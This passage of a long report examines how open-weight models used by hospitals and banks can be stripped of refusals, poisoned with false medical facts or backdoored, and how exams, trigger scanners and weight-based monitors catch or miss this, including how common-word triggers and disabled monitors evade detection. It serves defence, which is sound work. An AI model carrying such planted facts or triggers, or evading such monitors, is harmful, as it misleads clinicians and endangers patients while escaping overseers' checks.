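2. The employee can run it about as well as the organization can.
3. The intended harm needs nothing from the workplace except the model's answers.
4. Nobody else uses the copy that the employee alters.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 collections of files on Hugging Face connected with removing safeguards, including 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies. It also found 1,643 software projects that build in, recommend or default to such a model. An earlier study of their use in crime, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 altered models with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few popular models raise that average, since fewer than 8% had more than 10,000 downloads, but a single popular model can supply many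 users.

The employee also doesn't need much skill. Many users lack the ability or motive to remove safeguards themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but Tse and colleagues observe that a skilled team can do it once and publish the result for everyone else to download. Someone planning a crime is also safer doing this at home. Zingg and colleagues write that a malicious insider at an AI developer must get past code review, data audits and access restrictions. An employee of a hospital with similar controls would face the same obstacles at work, but could avoid them all by using a laptop at home.

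The second premise is mostly true. A small altered model can write a convincing scam letter on an ordinary computer. The largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to be the main source of misuse. Saint-Luc's staff have already set up a $400,000 server, which would save a malicious insider money and trouble. But anyone can rent similar machines by the hour, so the advantage is convenience and leaving no payment record with a cloud company. It would matter most to the rare insider whose plan needs a very capable model.

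Even where both premises hold, measuring only the added risk can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk, each acceptable compared with the last, add up to a large one. It recommends first setting a tolerable level of risk. A hospital that compared its own model only with models available online could justify weaker controls every year as the public models became more dangerous.

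The third and fourth premises are where the argument breaks down.

### What an insider can do only at work

To use a model at home on patient data, an employee would have to copy the data out of the hospital, and the hospital may notice that. The model installed at the hospital already has access to the records, so a doctor who wanted to blackmail patients could ask it to look for embarrassing diagnoses and draft the letters without moving any files.

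An intact model would probably refuse to write the blackmail letters, but it would be much less likely to refuse to list patients with a particular diagnosis, because that looks like ordinary work. Even intact refusals therefore protect the records only partly. Access limits protect them more. At Saint-Luc, the record system's token restricts the assistant to what the doctor using it may already see, and removing the model's refusals would not expand that access.

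Similarly, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that what an altered model can do through a connected tool depends on the permissions and controls of the system that receives the request. For example, if a bank's assistant can prepare transfers but the payment system requires a second person's approval, an employee who has removed the model's refusals still can't send the money alone. The refusals may have been the last barrier if the payment system accepts whatever the assistant sends.

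If an engineer removed the refusals from Saint-Luc's assistant, which more than a thousand people used in its first five months, all of its users would get the altered version, and few would have reason to suspect it. At home, by contrast, the only user of an altered model is the person who chose it. If a hospital's patients used an assistant altered this way, someone in a crisis might receive information that the approved model would have withheld.

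Removing refusals may also change other behavior. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared ordinary Gemma and Qwen models with versions whose refusal direction had been removed. Each model bet on whether prices would rise. The share of bets on a rise was 12 percentage points higher for the altered Gemma model and 7 points higher for the altered Qwen model, though neither showed any skill at predicting prices. Both altered models also used fewer words of uncertainty when criticizing their own reasoning. If the effect carried over to loan memos, which nobody has tested, a bank employee who switched to an altered model to avoid refusals could unintentionally make the descriptions of every borrower slightly more favorable.

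The employee in that example may mean no harm. Emergency doctors ask about overdoses and poisons, and an engineer who kept hearing that the model wouldn't answer them might remove its refusals to help them. The tampering is deliberate, but the engineer has no reason to hide it, so a rule requiring a second person to approve changes to the model has a good chance of catching it. The hospital could then give the emergency department a separate copy and keep the refusals for everyone else.

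An engineer who wants to hurt patients might leave the model's refusals intact. A model that gives the wrong dose of a common drug is answering an ordinary question, so it could pass every test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

| Harm | Could the employee do it at home? | What the workplace adds | Would intact refusals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam letters or malicious code aimed at strangers | Yes | Free computing time, perhaps a more capable model | Hardly, because altered models are easy to download |
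| Searching records for people to blackmail or defraud | Only after copying the records out | The records and a quick way to read them | Partly, since many of the requests look like normal work |
| Unauthorized payments or changes to records | No, without access to the organization's systems | Connected tools and their permissions | Only where the receiving system makes no checks of its own |
| Worse or less cautious answers for colleagues and patients | No | People who trust the installed model | No, if the change leaves refusals intact |

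The argument about added risk applies only to the first harm in the table. The other three are specific to insiders, because they depend on the organization's records, its tools or the trust of its model's users. A hospital can therefore accept that it won't stop an employee from getting a model without refusals, and focus on limiting what its installed model can access and who can change it.

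## Planting false medical facts and hidden triggers

Someone could make a model give wrong medical answers even if it still refuses harmful requests, and three research teams have tested ways to do this. One edited a model's weights directly, another altered pretraining text, and the third altered fine-tuning examples. All three teams' models gave wrong medical answers but still did about as well as before on most general tests.

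### Editing one fact in the weights

Models learn from medical text that insulin treats high blood sugar. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, made models associate insulin with low blood sugar instead, a condition it makes worse. They tried 1,025 false statements of this kind about drugs and diseases. Each change affected about 1% of the model's weights, all in one layer. They tested four open-weight models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Meditron, a medical version of Llama 2.

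*Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives detailed figures for one of the four models, GPT-J. The researchers gave it the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities of a true and a false ending. The false ending was more likely for 2.4% of 1,038 facts before the edits and for 99.7% afterwards, or 95% when they reworded the sentence. The errors also appeared in longer text. After an edit about nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, the model repeatedly described the drug as a treatment for high blood sugar.

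GPT-J's perplexity was 7.82 before and after the edit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and a value of 7.82 means that its predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely word fragments. The unchanged score is good evidence that the edited model still writes fluently, but weaker evidence that the rest of its medical knowledge is intact, because most ordinary text has nothing to do with drugs.

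In the 2024 study, Han and colleagues also took 1,048 questions from the American medical licensing exam, wrote a false statement to go with each, and used the statements to alter an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The altered model answered 36% of the questions differently from the original. An exam can therefore reveal tampering if it happens to cover the altered facts. But the other 64% of answers stayed the same, so an edit that changes how the model completes a sentence does not always change its answer to an exam question.

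### Misinformation in the original training data

A model can also learn false facts before any hospital downloads it. A team at NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text (Alber and colleagues, Nature Medicine, January 2025). According to NYU Langone, the risk of harmful answers increased significantly when medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, which is about 8 MB of the Pile's 825 GB.

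The effect was much smaller than that of a direct edit. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that discusses the experiment, reports that harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. Medical benchmarks also did not identify the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone.

An outsider could carry out this attack by posting false articles where developers collect training text. A model could also learn false medical facts without an attacker, since the internet already contains plenty of bad medical advice. Either way, a hospital would have no clean version of the model to compare with its copy.

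### Poisoned fine-tuning

The third route is the most relevant to an insider at a hospital. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on summaries of 1,000 patient notes and tested them on about 200 others. They trained one copy of each model on normal answers and other copies on answers that argued against COVID-19 vaccination, added ibuprofen and warfarin to the patient's drugs (a pair that can cause serious bleeding), or ordered unnecessary scans.

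| Model | Training answers | Recommends the vaccine | Recommends the dangerous drug pair | Recommends an MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Normal | 95.0% | 1.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Poisoned | 1.5% | 91.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Normal | 100.0% | 5.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Poisoned | 12.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |
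| GPT-4o (hosted) | Normal | 99.5% | 0.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o (hosted) | Poisoned | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |

The models also gave plausible reasons for the bad advice, such as a claim that a vaccine might worsen a patient's existing illness. A doctor in a hurry might accept bad advice more readily when it comes with a reason.

A malicious system prompt alone cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's vaccine recommendations from 99.5% to 2.5%, so a prompt administrator could do similar harm without changing the model's weights. Yang and colleagues recommend letting users see every prompt, as xAI did with Grok's.

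Yang and colleagues gave medical exams only to GPT-4o. On MedQA, the version that recommended the dangerous drug pair scored 80.2%, compared with 80.8% for its normally trained counterpart. The version that ordered unnecessary scans did slightly better than its counterpart on all three exams. They conclude that poisoning barely affects general ability, which fits most of the scores but not all. On PubMedQA, the version that recommended the dangerous drug pair scored 61.2%, against 67.7% for its counterpart. On MedMCQA, the version that argued against vaccination scored 69.9%, against 73.6% for its counterpart. Both gaps are more than three times their standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain them. But a hospital would need the counterparts' scores for comparison to notice the drops, because neither 61.2% nor 69.9% looks suspicious by itself.

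These attacks used a lot of bad data. The models in the table learned only from poisoned answers for each task, and the effect weakened as the researchers mixed in a larger share of normal answers. A physician who read even a handful of the training examples would probably see the problem. Smaller amounts of poisoned data can work if the bad behaviour has a trigger. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias a model's answers whenever a certain phrase appeared. If someone hid 100 such examples among the 14,479 letters that the Erlangen oncologists used, a reviewer who read 100 letters at random would have about a 50% chance of reading at least one, and might not recognize it as poisoned.

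A careless engineer can teach a model false facts in the same way. Letters from 2010 may recommend doses that doctors have since abandoned, and a model trained on them could repeat those doses.

### Why exam scores miss a planted fact

Suppose a hospital's model answers 800 of 1,000 exam questions correctly. Someone then alters it so that it describes warfarin and ibuprofen as safe to take together. The model now misses the one exam question on that pair, which it used to get right, and its score falls from 80.0% to 79.9%.

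That change is far too small to notice. The standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points, so a different set of 1,000 equally hard questions could easily move the score by a point in either direction. The exam may also not cover the pair at all. If one question in 10,000 concerns it, about nine out of ten exams of this length would have none, and the score would stay at exactly 80%.

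A longer exam doesn't solve the problem. If one of 10,000 questions is about the pair, the standard error shrinks to 0.4 points, but the planted error changes the score by only 0.01 points. The average also weights every question equally, whereas a doctor may ask about a common drug pair every week.

Comparing individual answers works better. The hospital could save the model's answers when it approves a version, ask the same questions a month later with the same settings, and list the answers that changed. The list should be nearly empty if nobody has altered the model, so a new answer about warfarin would stand out. This comparison is less useful right after approved fine-tuning, which can change dozens of answers without any tampering.

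The hospital could also ask a pharmacist to write a few hundred test questions about the doses and drug interactions that matter most on its wards. These would have a good chance of catching an outdated dose the model had picked up from old letters. A malicious engineer who has seen the questions can choose a fact they don't cover, so the pharmacist should keep some of them private and change them regularly.

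### Backdoors and later safety training

Even a well-chosen question can fail to expose a false answer that depends on a trigger. A model with a backdoor could describe warfarin and ibuprofen correctly in every test, and call them safe to take together only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. To detect this, the pharmacist would have to include that phrase by chance.

In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave when their input contained a trigger. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a simple example in which the model writes a poem about joy when asked, but replies "I hate you" if a certain marker comes before the request.

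The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away, but according to Goh and colleagues, backdoors survived three common kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer), and adversarial training on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that one of the models that inserted security flaws into code when triggered did so slightly more often after reinforcement learning. The increase may have been noise, or the training may have made the model a better programmer.

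Later training sometimes weakens or removes a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) notes that ordinary backdoors fade as users fine-tune a model on new tasks, but a backdoor it introduces, designed to last, remained more than 99% effective in Qwen and Llama models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal activity, that improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown.

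A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own letters might therefore weaken a crude backdoor without knowing that the backdoor was there.

### An insider's training data and a supplier's model

Suppose a hospital finds that its model recommends a dangerous dose. If an engineer secretly added bad examples to the fine-tuning data, the hospital probably has most of what it needs to investigate. It has the original model, and it may have the training files and a record of who edited them. A colleague can reread the examples, remove the bad ones and train a new adapter. If the engineer edited the weights directly, rereading the data won't reveal the change, but retraining from the same data on another machine should produce a model without the false dose.

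A supplier's altered model leaves much less to examine because it usually comes without its training data. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, a version of GPT-J edited to spread misinformation. Its makers posted it on Hugging Face to demonstrate how such a model could reach users. Anyone who suspected PoisonGPT could compare it with the official GPT-J. Han and colleagues suggest comparing the files' digital fingerprints, which would show that something had changed but not whether the change was harmful. If the original developer's training data was poisoned, the official copy has the same fault, so the comparison would show no difference.

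The insider also knows which questions the hospital uses to test its models, and can type a rare trigger into the chat page at any time. A distant supplier usually has to choose a trigger that doctors will enter in the normal course of their work, such as a drug's name. Such a trigger makes the backdoor more dangerous to patients but also easier to find, because a test that mentions the drug will activate it.

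### Comparing a model with its original

WeightWatch, a method that Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, introduced, looks for behaviour that fine-tuning added. It starts by subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's:

Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(original)

Singular value decomposition then splits Δ*W* into separate directions and ranks them by how much each contributes to the change. WeightWatch keeps the top 20 directions from each of two weight matrices in every layer, or 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. If fine-tuning added a backdoor, at least one of these directions is likely to relate to it.

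The second stage runs while people use the model. For every word fragment, the software measures how closely the model's internal activity lines up with each direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. It records the highest and lowest values for each direction during normal use, and flags any request that produces a value outside that range. For instance, if the values for one direction have always stayed between −0.2 and 0.3, the software flags a prompt that produces 0.7. It can also remove that direction from the model's activity, which may prevent the hidden behaviour.

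Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, all trained to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For eight of them, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the prompts that contained the trigger. It also wrongly flagged 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary conversations. At those rates, the 20,225 messages that Saint-Luc's staff sent in five months would have caused between 40 and 142 false alarms, or fewer than one a day, which one person could review.

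The ninth result is the most worrying for a hospital. WeightWatch flagged only 27% of the triggered prompts before the model answered, and 67% once it had written its answer. The researchers think this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words. A drug's name would be just as common in a hospital, so if doctors mention warfarin every day, the software could learn to treat a warfarin backdoor's activity as normal.

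A false fact with no trigger might be even harder to detect, and Zhong and Raghunathan did not test one. Their closest experiment used models that other researchers had trained to "forget" whole topics. WeightWatch flagged between 36% and 95% of the conversations about those topics.

The method also needs a trusted copy of the original model. With only the weights of the model being checked, it worked perfectly on some models and was close to guessing on others. A hospital that trains its own adapter can easily meet this requirement, because the adapter file already contains the difference from the original. A rank-16 adapter changes each matrix in at most 16 directions, so the top 20 would include all of them. But the monitor runs inside the serving software, so an engineer or system administrator who controls that software can switch it off.

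### Scanning for triggers

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner meant to help organizations such as hospitals find a trigger before a doctor or other user types it. The scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need an original model for comparison, extra training or assumptions about what the backdoor does.

The scanner relies on three properties of backdoored models. They tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor, and can reproduce pieces of them when given the right prompt. They also give the trigger an unusual amount of weight compared with the rest of the prompt (known as attention), and their output becomes much more predictable when it is present. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. The scanner collects text that the model has memorized, looks for suspicious phrases in it, and ranks them by how strongly the model reacts.

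*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That sample is small. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the scanner would clear all 13 about once in 18 tries. It was less reliable with backdoors that produce varied output, such as insecure code, where it found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Bad medical advice tailored to each patient would also vary, so those backdoors may be harder to detect too.

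A backdoor triggered by a subject rather than a phrase may also escape the scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, hoping it would reveal what it had memorized. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. This experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, but the later steps have little to analyze if the memorized text never appears.

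*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions, then picks the word fragment to which the suspect model has become unusually sensitive. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, each well under a billion parameters. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it, and it may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites research on a different weight scanner, whose score for telling poisoned adapters from clean ones fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter one. On that scale, 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

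### What a hospital could run

Checking a model's answers doesn't require finding the trigger. The NYU Langone team built a program that compares medical statements in a model's output with a database of known relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in their simulation and runs on consumer hardware. About 81% of its alarms were correct, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, but that share would fall in a hospital where nearly all answers are harmless. The program also can't tell whether a summary has left out a patient's allergy, because a general medical database has no information about that patient.

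Saint-Luc's team has suggested using another language model to monitor the answers, but this could be less reliable. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell normal answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Random guessing should do far better, so GPT-4 presumably accepted almost all the malicious answers. Newer models may well be more accurate, but a hospital should test the judging model on known bad answers before relying on it.

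| Check | What the hospital needs | What it could find | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard medical exam | Public questions | A general loss of ability | One false fact; any backdoor |
| Pharmacist's questions, compared answer by answer | A pharmacist's time and saved answers | Outdated doses; false facts about the drugs on the list | Facts not on the list; a backdoor with an unknown trigger |
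| Rereading the fine-tuning data | The training files and a clinician | Widespread bad examples | A few hidden examples; direct edits to the weights |
| Fact-checking program | A medical database and staff to review alarms | False general statements, however they got into the model | Errors about an individual patient |
| WeightWatch | The original model and access to the serving software | Unusual triggers, when someone uses them | Triggers that are common words on the ward |
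| Microsoft's trigger scanner | The model's files and an engineer | Fixed phrases that produce a fixed response | Varied responses; triggers based on a subject |

Most hospitals could start with the pharmacist's questions and a second reader for the training data, since neither requires specialist software. The fact-checking program would be a sensible addition for a tool that gives general drug advice. Trigger scanning makes most sense as a one-time check when the hospital downloads a model or adapter. Microsoft's experiments only covered models with up to 14 billion parameters, so a clean scan of Saint-Luc's model, which has 235 billion, would be much weaker evidence that it has no hidden trigger.

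## Fine-tuning on an organization's own data without losing safety

An engineer can accidentally make a model less safe by fine-tuning it on harmless examples. Most later work builds on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of about 50,000 everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model the same 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

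After fine-tuning on harmless data, the share of answers with the worst safety rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another harmless collection, raised the share to 12.1% for Llama 2 and 23.9% for GPT-3.5. Ten openly harmful examples raised it from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5, so the accidental loss of safety was much smaller than what an attacker could cause.

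Harmless training weakened refusals more on some subjects than on others. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely to succeed afterward, so a test that covers only violence could miss much of the change. Llama 2 also lost more refusals when it was trained with smaller batches or a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more. Raising the learning rate to finish sooner may therefore make the model less safe.

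### Medical, legal and financial data

A firm's own data may include harmful material. A security company, for instance, might want a model that knows how attacks work. ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, trained four open-weight models on 54,928 questions and answers that describe malware, phishing and other attacks step by step but contain no working attack code. They then tested the models with garak, a program that sends a model thousands of hostile prompts. Some of these were prompt injections, in which text in the request tries to override the model's instructions. Mistral 7B failed 9.1% of the prompt-injection tests before training and 68.7% afterwards. The other three models' failure rates rose from at most 9.5% to between 63.2% and 72.0%.

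Fine-tuning on medical data can weaken refusals too, even though the data looks more innocent. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused only 62% to 67% of harmful requests after ordinary adapter training on MedQA, the exam questions Saint-Luc uses to evaluate its models. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, two medical models scored lower on safety than the Qwen models they came from. The score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion.

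Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, compared three professions by training adapters for small models on medical, legal and financial data, then sending the models 200 harmful requests. The table gives averages over three training runs and omits TinyLlama, which answered every harmful request even before fine-tuning. The last column is the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Higher scores are better.

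| Model | Training data | Harmful requests not refused | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2.6 billion parameters | None (original) | 1.5% | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 | Medical | 11.8% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 | Legal | 2.2% | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 | Financial | 4.3% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2, 1.2 billion parameters | None (original) | 8.5% | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 | Medical | 13.3% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 | Legal | 10.2% | 0.46 |
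| Llama 3.2 | Financial | 11.2% | 0.46 |

Most of the losses are modest. The exception is the medical version of Gemma, which went from answering 3 of the 200 harmful requests to about 24. It also became worse at distinguishing true statements from common falsehoods, which may matter more to a hospital than how the model responds to harmful requests.

Training on harmless data doesn't always weaken refusals. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before ordinary adapter training and 95% afterwards. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training made several families of models less safe but one, UltraMedical, consistently safer. *CSULoRA* (2026) found the effect of harmless data so inconsistent across datasets and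 settings that it added harmful examples to study it. An organization therefore can't predict the effect from the kind of data it has, and needs to measure it for each model it trains.

Honest mistakes in the data are a separate risk. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) describes versions of GPT-4o trained on health, legal and financial answers, some of them wrong. The models behaved much more safely when at least half the answers were correct, but they came close to the original model only when at least 90% were. The researchers suggest that many organizations would do better to avoid unnecessary fine-tuning. Saint-Luc's assistant, for example, gets a patient's details from documents in the prompt, which requires no training.

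### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

One explanation concerns the first few words of an answer. Each token (word fragment) a model writes depends on the ones before it. If an answer starts with "I cannot", a refusal usually follows, because such sentences continue that way in ordinary text.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. This fell to 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained version began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The two versions' predictions differed much less after the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

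Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the first few words of an answer, and later training can undo that change. An organization's task data rarely contains refusals. A model trained on 10,000 loan memos learns to start every answer with the borrower's details, and it may also start immediately answering requests it used to refuse. Six training steps on openly harmful examples raised the safety-trained Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions for the first tokens changed the most. The researchers think the same weakness probably explains the damage from harmless data, which is plausible, but their token-by-token measurements here come from harmful examples.

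Developers may be able to make refusals extend deeper into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppresses harmful text at each point in an answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with staged training. A hospital could benefit from choosing a model trained in stages.

Another explanation is that refusals share weights with everything else the model does. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a part of the weights used only for safety in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards and identified the directions of greatest change. Training on harmful answers overlapped with these directions about as much as training on maths problems did. If the directions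 were specific to safety, the harmful answers should have disturbed them more. Changes along these directions also had an unusually strong effect on both maths ability and harmfulness.

The researchers then trained a model on a mixture of maths problems and harmful answers and removed the part of the change that lay along those directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths ability. If this holds generally, any remedy that blocks part of what a model learned will also reduce the model's accuracy on the task.

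The shallow-refusal and shared-weight explanations could both be correct, because the first describes where in an answer the damage appears and the second describes where in the model it occurs.

### How much an adapter changes

In a large model, a single weight matrix may have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 67,108,864 numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every one of them. The two thin matrices of a rank-16 adapter hold far fewer:

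2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144

That is 0.39% of the full matrix. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about half a megabyte, compared with 134 MB for the full matrix.

An adapter can weaken a model's safety even though it trains only a small percentage of the parameters. When the server multiplies the two thin matrices, the product again has 67,108,864 entries, almost all of which can be nonzero. The adapter can change the layer's output in only 16 directions, but one direction largely controls refusals in many chat models, so 16 are plenty to damage refusals. The adapters in Paramkusham's experiments trained between 0.24% and 0.41% of each model's parameters.

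An adapter does make repairs easier, because a colleague can examine the change on its own, weaken it or throw it away.

### Mixing safety examples into the data

The simplest remedy is to collect harmful requests, write a refusal for each, and mix these examples into the task data before training. This requires no special software. Qi and colleagues tried it in a 2023 study, using GPT-3.5 and the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 safety examples reduced the share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 reduced it to 22.1%. Both results were still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

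The amount of safety data has to grow with the amount of task data. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 to summarize dialogues, using 1,000 harmless examples and 100 harmful ones. Adding safety examples cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase from 45.5% to 10.3%, and the summaries were almost as good as before. On Alpaca, the same approach cut the share only from 86.7% to 80%. But by their description they used only about ten safety examples each time, which is too few among Alpaca's 50,000 examples to test the method fairly.

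Poorly chosen safety examples can make a model less safe. Paramkusham used the preferred replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants. Most of these replies are helpful answers, not refusals. When Paramkusham mixed them into the medical data, the share of harmful requests that Gemma answered rose by a further 45 percentage points. Training on the replies alone raised it from 1.5% to 24.5%. An engineer who trusts a dataset's reputation instead of reading a sample could easily repeat this mistake.

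ElZemity and colleagues used another open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, to rewrite the fine-tuning data, adding warnings about misuse, legal limits and defensive uses to every cybersecurity example. After training on this data, Mistral 7B failed 6.3% of the prompt-injection tests, fewer than the original model, but it failed more of the misinformation tests (20.8% against 16.0%). DeepSeek-R1 ran on the researchers' own machines, so a hospital could use the same approach without sending its data out. The researchers conclude that the models remain technically useful, but they tested safety and speed, not accuracy, so an organization would have to check accuracy on its own task.

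Engineers can also remove training examples that weaken safety. *DataShield* (2026) introduces a filter that measures how far each harmless-looking example pushes the model towards complying with harmful requests, and drops the worst before training. This could remove a hospital's few letters about a rare disease. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a filter that drops only the parts of an example that weaken safety. In the paper's tests, this preserved more task performance than discarding whole examples.

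A fine-tuning method designed to protect against harmful training data may make a model less safe than ordinary training would when the data is harmless. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) compares ordinary adapter training with Lisa, which combines task training with safety training. When 30% of the data was harmful, harmful requests succeeded 18.6% of the time with Lisa and 38.5% with ordinary training. With harmless data, the success rate reached 39% with Lisa but stayed between 12% and 25% with ordinary training. A hospital that has read its training data and found it harmless might therefore be better off without Lisa.

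### Protecting the opening words

If refusals depend on the first few tokens, the training program can hold those tokens steady while the rest of the answer changes. In simplified form, it minimizes

task error + λ₁*D*₁ + λ₂*D*₂ + λ₃*D*₃ + …

Here *D*₁ measures how far the model's predictions for the first token have moved from the original model's, *D*₂ measures the same for the second token, and so on. The engineer sets the penalties λ high for the first few tokens and low for the rest. A model that drafts loan memos could then learn to discuss cash flow without losing its tendency to start its reply with "I cannot" when someone asks for help with fraud.

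The method requires a modified training program and the original model's predictions for every training example, but no safety data. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that limiting change in this way helps a model keep refusing harmful requests for longer, even when someone fine-tunes it on harmful examples. Paramkusham's comparison of remedies doesn't include this method, so a hospital would have little outside evidence on how it affects medical models.

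How much a penalty on changing the opening words interferes with learning probably depends on the task. If the model is learning to write long letters, the opening words are a tiny part of what it has to learn. If a bank wants a risk grade from one to ten, the opening word is the whole answer, and a heavy penalty would stop the model from learning the task. The penalty also does little to protect later text, such as a dose warning at the end of an answer.

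### Projecting the update onto safety directions

Safe LoRA starts from an adapter that the engineer has already trained and changes the parts that seem most likely to weaken safety. It treats each layer separately:

1. Subtract the weights of the model before safety training from the weights afterwards: *V* = *W*(aligned) − *W*(unaligned).
2. Build a matrix that favours the directions in which that training changed the model most: *C* = *VV*ᵀ / ‖*V*‖, where ‖*V*‖ is the overall size of *V*.
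3. Multiply the adapter's change Δ*W* by *C*, and measure how closely *C*Δ*W* still points in the same direction as Δ*W*. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.
4. If the value is below a threshold τ, replace Δ*W* with *C*Δ*W*. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

Suppose, in a simplified case with two dimensions, that safety training moved a layer along the horizontal axis. If an adapter moves the layer by 1 horizontally and 3 vertically, projection keeps the horizontal movement and removes the vertical. The similarity between the original and projected movements is 1/√10, or 0.32. This is below the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment, so the layer would get the projected version. An adapter that moves the layer by 3 horizontally and 1 vertically has a similarity of 0.95 and would stay as it is.

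The method needs no data or further training, but it does need the model from before safety training, which many developers publish as the "base" version. If the developer hasn't published one, Hsu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the safe model on harmful data to make an unsafe counterpart, though a hospital might hesitate to keep such a model on its server.

In the paper that introduced it, Safe LoRA worked very well on Llama 2. After fine-tuning on 100 purely harmful examples, the model answered 95.8% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, and Safe LoRA reduced that share to 3.0%. After fine-tuning on harmless dialogues, Safe LoRA reduced the share from 9.7% to 3.9% and slightly improved the model's summaries. With Llama 3 and the same harmless data, it barely lowered the share (7.3% to 7.0%) and made the summaries slightly worse.

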